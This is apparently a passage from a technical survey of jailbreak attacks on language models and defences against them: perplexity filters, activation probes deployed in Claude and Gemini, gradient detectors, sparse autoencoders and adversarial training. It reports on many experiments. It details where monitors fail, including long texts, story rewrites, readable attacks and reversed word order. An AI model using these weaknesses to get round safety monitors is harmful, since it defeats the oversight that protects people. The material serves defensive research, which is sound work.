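In *On the Hardness of Junking LLMs*, Rando and Vaiter (2026) studied inputs made entirely of optimized tokens. These inputs lack the readable request that comes before a suffix and tells the model what to write about, so the search has to find tokens that supply the topic as well as prevent a refusal.

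Such strings were harder to find than suffixes. A deliberately simple search succeeded for 52% of 50 targets on Gemma 7B, 62% on Llama 2 7B, 64% on Qwen2.5 7B and 90% on Mistral 7B. Earlier work had reached 100% on the same targets and models, using a similar search and far fewer attempts, by adding a suffix to a carefully written prompt. A readable request evidently makes the search much easier, which fits the earlier observation that a suffix only has to stop the model from refusing.

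Rando and Vaiter also conclude that the effect is spread over many tokens, because replacing one token at a time hardly changed the probability of the target. But they measured this with the best of several random replacements at each step, and a typical replacement may well have lowered that probability more. Their strings were also much longer than the ten-token prompts in which a few tokens accounted for most of the effect.

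All the strings had much higher perplexity than natural text, and the gap was even larger than for suffixes. Rando and Vaiter take this as evidence that the strings are "natural backdoors", meaning triggers that arose by accident during training. But, as with the rare tokens in evil twins, the search alone could explain the high perplexity, because it drew replacement tokens at random from the whole vocabulary.

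### What a high perplexity reveals

High perplexity is a useful clue to how someone produced a prompt, because few people have an innocent reason to run a search like GCG. But it doesn't measure the prompt's influence on the model. A gibberish prompt and a readable one can produce the same target answer, and a perplexity filter will flag only the gibberish one. It will also flag a harmless line of code that has no unusual effect.

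Training a model to resist strange-looking text evidently doesn't guarantee protection against readable text either. Google trained Gemini 2.5 on examples of successful attacks, including ones with random-looking tokens. On the calendar task, which was not part of this training, the success rate of attacks with such tokens fell from 98.6% on Gemini 2.0 to zero on Gemini 2.5. The success rate of the best readable attack fell only from 100% to 94.6%.

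Defenders of simple filters can reply that a defence can be worth having even if it doesn't stop every attack. Jain and colleagues point out that the text searches they studied used 513,000 model evaluations, and that each attack took about 100,000 to a million times as much computation as an attack on an image classifier. When they made low perplexity part of the search's goal, GCG had trouble finding strings that were both effective and probable enough to pass the windowed filter. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) likewise argues that filters make fluency a requirement for attackers, and compares attacks by both their fluency and the computation they need.

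A filter that only makes gibberish attacks more expensive may lead attackers to switch to readable ones, which cost less than $10 to develop against the undefended Gemini 2.0. An attacker can also reuse a gibberish string that works on many prompts, which spreads the cost of finding it.

Filters are easier to justify when they only decide which prompts need a closer look, because a false alarm then uses some extra computation instead of causing a rejected request. Alshaalan and Rodrigues used their entropy detector to send only suspicious prompts to Llama Guard, a separate model that classifies prompts as safe or unsafe. On mostly harmless traffic, this cut calls to Llama Guard by 17% to 22% without making detection noticeably worse.

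## Can defences based on the model's internals do better?

A perplexity filter depends on a prompt's wording, but prompts with very different wording can have the same effect on a model. That effect has to pass through the model's activations, so a defence that uses them might stop both gibberish and readable attacks. Some of these defences try to recognize a harmful request from the activations and block the answer. Others change the model so that the attack no longer works.

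### Judging a request from its activations

The cheapest way to recognize a harmful request is a linear probe. It multiplies the activation $h_t$ at token $t$ by a vector of learned weights $w$, adds a constant $b$, and converts the resulting score into a probability that the text is harmful:

$$z_t = w^{\top} h_t + b, \qquad p_t = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z_t}}$$

In the two-dimensional example used for the refusal direction, harmful requests had an average activation of (5, 3) and harmless ones (1, 0). A probe with $w$ = (0.8, 0.6) and $b$ = −4 gives the harmful average a score of 1.8 and a probability of 86%, and the harmless average a score of −3.2 and a probability of 4%. The refusal direction is the difference between two averages, whereas a probe's weights come from training on labelled examples. Training finds the direction that best separates the labels, whether or not the model uses that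 direction.

Probes need very little extra computation because the model computes the activations anyway. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a probe on all 46 layers of a model with 4,096 numbers per activation needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, over 20,000 times as many. Anthropic reported in 2025 that linear probes performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the monitored model.

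Training a probe to work while the model is still writing is harder, because each label applies to a whole exchange. Two conversations might begin with the same harmless chemistry question, and only one of them go on to something dangerous. Ordinary training would push the probe towards 50% on the shared opening. Cunningham and colleagues therefore average the scores over 16 neighbouring tokens, which gives $\bar z_t$, and weight each position's training error by

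$$w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_{s} e^{\bar z_s/\tau}}$$

With $\tau = 1$, the value used, averaged scores of −3, −3 and 2 give the last position almost 99% of the weight. The probe can then rate the opening as harmless with little penalty, as long as it gives a high score once the danger appears. The averaging keeps a single odd token from setting off an alarm. Removing either the averaging or the weighting let more attacks through.

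The researchers tested a probe on Claude Sonnet 4 with about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to get information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They set each detector's threshold so that it flagged 0.1% of ordinary conversations. The probe missed about 1.4% of the attacks, only slightly more than a version of Claude Haiku 4.5 trained to classify the text. However, the probe flagged more harmless scientific questions.

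Combining the activation probe with the text classifier worked much better than using either alone, and better than combining two text classifiers, because the probe and the text classifier had less similar scores than the two text classifiers did. This may be because activations contain information that a text classifier doesn't extract, but two very different kinds of detector might make different mistakes anyway.

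### Probes in deployed models

Anthropic built a system of this kind for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A probe monitors every exchange and sends suspicious ones, about 5.5% of traffic, to the text classifier. The system then combines the scores from the probe and the classifier. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the system would have refused 0.05% of requests. It needed about 40 times less computation than an earlier text classifier that checked every exchange, partly because the newer classifier was more efficient.

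Paid testers made about 198,000 attempts to break the system over an estimated 1,700 hours. They found one attack that drew detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions, and none that worked on all eight. An older system, with separate classifiers for prompts and replies, had 13 such weaknesses in 695,000 attempts. At that rate, we would expect three or four in 198,000 attempts, and if the attempts were independent, the chance of finding at most one would be about 12%. The improvement is probably real, but the evidence is weaker than the number of attempts suggests. The test also provides little evidence about strings found by gradient search, since the attackers were people sending queries to the system.

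Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and report that Google has deployed such probes in Gemini. These probes examine only the prompt. The researchers trained them mainly on short prompts and found that the simplest design failed badly on long ones. These are some of the error rates on Gemini 2.5 Flash:

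| Detector | Plain attacks missed | Known jailbreaks missed | Attacks in long texts missed | Attacks rewritten as stories missed | Harmless long texts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 13.7% | 70.5% | 99.1% | 47.6% | 0.5% |
| Linear probe, highest running average | 11.4% | 3.0% | 1.7% | 14.2% | 13.6% |
| Nonlinear probe, highest ten-token average | 8.6% | 2.4% | 3.0% | 42.5% | 1.2% |
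| Gemini 2.5 Flash, classifying the text | 8.6% | 8.7% | 6.1% | 20.7% | 0.7% |

Averaging fails because a long text dilutes the score of a short request. Suppose a harmful request has 20 tokens with a score of 3 each, and 99,980 tokens of harmless code with a score of −1 follow it. The average is about −1, almost the same as for the code alone. The highest average over any ten consecutive tokens is still 3. But a text of that length contains nearly 100,000 such windows, so even very rare errors will set off false alarms, as happened with the running average. The probe in the third row, which Kramár and colleagues selected for further tests, does well at both detecting harmful requests and avoiding false alarms. Another probe, which they trained directly on long texts, did about as well but cost 22 times as much to train.

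The same reasoning suggests that some probes should withstand unreadable suffixes. A suffix comes after the request, so it can't lower the highest score among the request's tokens, but it can lower the average across the whole input. The averaging probe missed far more of the known jailbreaks in the table than the other two probes did. Those jailbreaks include appended suffixes but also other kinds of attack, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of suffixes.

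The selected probe missed more plain attacks than jailbreaks, even though the jailbreaks were built from the same kind of harmful prompts. It may therefore be responding partly to signs of a jailbreak as well as to the harmful request. That would explain why it did much worse on attacks rewritten as stories.

Overall, the best probes were about as accurate as Gemini 2.5 Flash at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Sending the least certain 8% of cases to Gemini reduced errors further, though that comparison is highly uncertain. In both companies' tests, the main advantage of probes over text classifiers was their lower cost.

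### Gradients across a conversation

Another internal signal is the gradient. A detector called GradSafe pairs a prompt with the reply "Sure" and computes how the model's parameters would have to change to make that reply more likely. Unsafe prompts tend to call for similar changes, so the detector compares each prompt's gradient with an average over known unsafe prompts:

$$S(x) = \cos\big(\nabla_{\theta}\mathcal{L}(x, \text{Sure}),\; g_{\text{unsafe}}\big)$$

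Here $\theta$ is a set of parameters where the difference is clearest. This uses more compute than a probe, because the gradient requires an extra backward pass through the model.

GradSafe was designed for single prompts. Sheta, Deuja and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, applied it to conversations by scoring groups of consecutive user turns and keeping the highest score. With groups of three turns on Llama 3.1 8B, 537 conversations in which people had broken a model's safeguards scored higher than harmless conversations written by another AI model 98% of the time. When the comparison used 2,000 real conversations instead, the figure fell to 76%. The threshold that worked best on the AI-written conversations flagged 9% of them but 91% of the real ones.

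The artificial conversations were short and polished and covered topics such as cooking, while real users discuss sensitive subjects and write role-play. The sample of real conversations also included some jailbreak attempts, which Sheta and colleagues left in because normal traffic includes them.

The detector also depended heavily on the kind of attack and on the model. The table shows how often an attack scored higher than a real harmless conversation, where 50% is chance:

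| Attacks and model | One turn at a time | Three turns | Whole conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written, Llama 3.1 8B | 81% | 76% | 74% |
| Automated, Llama 3.1 8B | 50% | 31% | 32% |
| Human-written, Qwen2.5 7B | 56% | 57% | 59% |

The automated attacks approach their goal gradually, through questions that each look innocent. They scored lower on GradSafe than ordinary conversation, although nobody had optimized them against it. The harmful content typically appears in the model's reply, which GradSafe doesn't examine. A probe that also monitors the reply, like the one for Claude, is more likely to catch it.

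Sheta and colleagues suggest that longer stretches of conversation dilute the unsafe signal with harmless text, much as long inputs did for the averaging probe. That fits the results on Llama but not on Qwen, where using the whole conversation worked best. Subtracting an estimate of the harmless context also made the detector less accurate, which is hard to explain if dilution is the only problem.

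### Passing activations through a sparse autoencoder

If an optimized input depends on unusual components of an activation, removing those components might disable it. Saiyed and colleagues tried this without changing the model's weights. They replaced the activation at one layer with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of it, so later layers received only what the autoencoder's active features captured.

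The researchers then ran GCG as an adaptive attack on the altered models, passing gradients through the autoencoder. Across six models with 2 to 70 billion parameters, the median attack success rate was 19%, compared with 55% for attacks optimized and tested on the original models. For BEAST, which doesn't use gradients, the median was 10%, compared with 19% on the original models.

The effect depended on how many features the autoencoder kept and which layer it was in. Saiyed and colleagues tested suffixes optimized on the original Gemma 2 9B, which succeeded 77.3% of the time on that model. The success rate fell to 0.9% with about 11 active features per token, 14.4% with 68, and 21.2% with 310. In a separate comparison of layers, the success rate was 0.9% with an autoencoder at layer 5, 13.9% at layer 20, and 51.4% at layer 35, presumably because the suffix has already had most of its effect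 by layer 35.

Keeping so few features probably damages the model's ordinary performance, but Saiyed and colleagues didn't run standard tests of it. The low attack success rates are therefore hard to interpret, because a model that has lost much of its ability will also give fewer useful answers to harmful requests. The paper does report that some placements made models more willing to answer plain harmful requests.

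The results for individual models raise another doubt. These are the success rates of GCG on the models with the autoencoder:

| Model | No suffix | Suffix optimized on the original model | Suffix optimized on the defended model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 8.3% | 7.1% | 23.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 1.8% | 9.2% | 38.1% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 33.5% | 38.5% | 41.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 26.1% | 22.5% | 14.2% |
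| Llama 3.3 70B | 10.1% | 18.1% | 5.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 16.1% | 9.6% | 16.1% |

On both Llama models, requests with an adaptive suffix succeeded less often than the same requests without one. The low figures therefore reflect a poor search, and 14.2% understates how vulnerable Llama 3.1 8B is. The gradient measurements support this. With the autoencoder in place, successive gradients on this model were more alike and the search ended with a 31% higher loss, which Saiyed and colleagues call stagnation.

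On Gemma 2 9B, by contrast, adaptive suffixes succeeded about four times as often as those optimized on the original model. The experiments on sparsity and layers used only suffixes optimized without the autoencoder, so they probably overstate the protection against an attacker who knows about it.

### Training the model on attacks

Adversarial training changes the model's weights. For a harmful request $x$ and a refusal $y$, it solves

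$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in \Delta}\; \mathcal{L}_{\theta}(x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

The inner step looks for the allowed change $\delta$ that makes the refusal least likely, and the outer step adjusts the weights $\theta$ so that the model refuses anyway. Training also has to include ordinary requests, or the model could learn to refuse everything.

For images, $\delta$ is a small change to the pixels. For text, the inner step would require a token search for every training example, which is very slow. Two alternatives are CAT, which changes the token embeddings directly, even to values that match no real token, and LAT, which changes activations inside the network. With either method, training can cover disturbances that no attacker could produce with text, and nobody needs to know which direction or feature an attack will use.

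Other methods do use such knowledge. Yu and colleagues train a model to keep refusing while they remove the refusal direction. DeepRefusal does the same at randomly chosen layers and token positions.

#### Several independent refusal directions

Fail-closed alignment, which Coalson and Hong developed, extends this idea to several directions. The name comes from safety engineering, where a system fails closed if a partial breakdown leaves it locked. Their ten-round training of Llama 3 8B appeared earlier as evidence about suffixes. Each round has three steps:

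1. Search for a direction whose removal makes the current model stop refusing.
2. Remove this direction and all those found earlier from the activations. If the columns of $Q$ are unit vectors at right angles to each other that span these directions, the operation is

$$h' = h - QQ^{\top}h$$

3. Train the model to refuse harmful requests with the directions removed. On harmless requests, leave the directions in place and train the model to stay close to its original answers.

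The training set contained 5,000 harmful and 4,700 harmless requests. Coalson and Hong compared the method with others on five chat models with 2 to 14 billion parameters. The table gives averages over the models. The first three columns are attack success rates, followed by the share of harmless but suspicious-sounding requests that the models answered and a score for the quality of their conversation:

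| Training | GCG | PAIR | All six attacks | Harmless requests answered | Conversation (0–10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 44.2% | 23.9% | 28.4% | 92.4% | 6.6 |
| CAT (embeddings) | 6.0% | 17.7% | 4.5% | 46.4% | 5.6 |
| LAT (activations) | 2.0% | 9.3% | 2.1% | 61.2% | 5.9 |
| DeepRefusal (one direction) | 6.3% | 10.9% | 3.3% | 59.6% | 5.8 |
| Fail-closed (several directions) | 1.7% | 2.3% | 1.6% | 79.6% | 6.3 |

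The researchers ran GCG and PAIR against every defended model rather than reusing old, fixed attack strings, which could have made the defences look stronger. CAT stopped most GCG suffixes but only about a quarter of PAIR's readable attacks, so testing a defence against one kind of attack isn't enough.

LAT stopped nearly as many attacks overall as fail-closed training, and the difference fell just short of statistical significance. Fail-closed training has a clearer advantage in causing fewer needless refusals. But this test used only 50 prompts per model, and fail-closed training had used 200 other prompts from the same collection, which may have given it an advantage over some of the other methods.

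The side effects also varied between models. Gemma 2 9B answered all of the harmless but suspicious-sounding requests before fail-closed training and 76% afterwards. For Llama 2 7B, the share fell from 72% to 46%, while for Qwen2.5 14B it rose slightly. Average accuracy on general knowledge and reasoning tests barely changed.

Requests with reversed word order still succeeded 21.5% of the time on Gemma 2 9B, down from 82%. Llama 3 8B also stayed highly vulnerable if an attacker could write the beginning of its reply.

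### Training a model to recover its prompt

In *Inverse Language Modeling towards Robust and Grounded LLMs*, Gabrielli, Sestito and Masi (2025) train a model to recover the prompt from the output as well as to predict the next token. They developed this method with evil twins in mind, reasoning that a garbled prompt can stand in for a readable one because the model's output is too loosely tied to the prompt's words.

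The recovery uses gradients. For a given continuation, the gradient at token $i$ indicates how that token's embedding $e_i$ should change to make the continuation more likely. In one version of the method, the model takes a step in that direction and passes the rescaled result through its own output layer $W$ to predict the token:

$$\hat x_i = \mathrm{softmax}\Big(W\,\mathrm{LayerNorm}\big(e_i - \nabla_{e_i}\mathcal{L}\big)\Big)$$

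The training loss adds the errors in these predictions to the usual next-token errors. If the method works, changes that make a continuation more likely should lead towards words that would sensibly come before it rather than gibberish. The idea comes from image classifiers, where gradients that look meaningful to people tend to accompany robustness.

Gabrielli and colleagues tested six variants on a very small model with three layers and a vocabulary of 2,048 tokens, trained on children's stories. The targets were harmless continuations from the stories. These are the results for the ordinary model and two of the variants:

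| Training | GCG success rate | Prompt tokens recovered | Perplexity on ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next token only | 95.9% | 20.9% | 4.83 |
| Recover every token, using embedding and gradient | 82.8% | 22.5% | 5.08 |
| Recover hidden tokens, using the gradient alone | 0.8% | 2.9% | 5.79 |

Four other variants had success rates between 85% and 89%, and the worst perplexity of any variant was 8.41. So most variants gave modest protection with a small to moderate loss of fluency.

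The variant with a success rate of 0.8% stands out, but judging by the table, it doesn't seem to be robust for the intended reason. If its robustness came from tying outputs more closely to prompts, it should have been good at recovering prompts, but it did much worse than the ordinary model. GCG uses gradients to choose its candidates, and this training changes the gradients directly, so they may have become a poor guide for the search. The researchers repeated the training, got the same result, and call for deeper investigation. Testing this variant with garbled prompts found on the ordinary model would be a useful first check, although they might also fail to transfer for other reasons.

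### Do these defences need a correct explanation?

A probe can work without anyone knowing why harmful and harmless requests produce different activations. It only needs a correlation that holds on new inputs, and its failures on long texts and stories show where the correlation doesn't hold. The autoencoder defence didn't involve understanding individual features either. Researchers could test whether the features matter at all by adding random noise as large as the autoencoder's reconstruction error to the activations. If the noise reduced attack success as much as the autoencoder did, the benefit would come from disturbing the activations in general.

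Monitoring particular features would require more confidence that they represent what their labels say. Small changes to an input can switch autoencoder features on or off, so a monitor that relies on a feature labelled "harm" could miss harmful content that the model still represents.

Understanding a model's internals also helps attackers, because they can target the same directions that defenders can strengthen. Kramár and colleagues write that their techniques, including the new probes, don't significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks. In January 2026, Anthropic acknowledged in *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* that no AI system on the market had perfectly robust defences.

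The defences most likely to benefit from an explanation of why attacks work are suppressing suffix dominance, which Ben-Tov and colleagues derived from their experiments on attention, and fail-closed training. Fail-closed training forces the model to find new ways to refuse, and this made a practical difference when Coalson and Hong tested it. They compared the full method with a version that removed only the newest refusal direction in each round, so that the model could fall back on earlier ones. On Gemma 2 2B, attacks succeeded about five times as often against this version. On Llama 3 8B, removing all ten of that version's directions led to harmful answers to 97% of requests, compared with 1% for the full method.

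But relying on one direction can't be the whole reason models are vulnerable. Removing the difference-of-means refusal direction from the LAT versions of Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 2B made them give harmful answers to 51.5% and 56.5% of requests. Refusal in these models therefore still depended heavily on a single direction, yet the six attacks succeeded only 2.0% and 3.3% of the time on average. LAT may have made that direction harder to suppress through text. Researchers could check this by measuring how much GCG suffixes reduce activation along it before and after the training.
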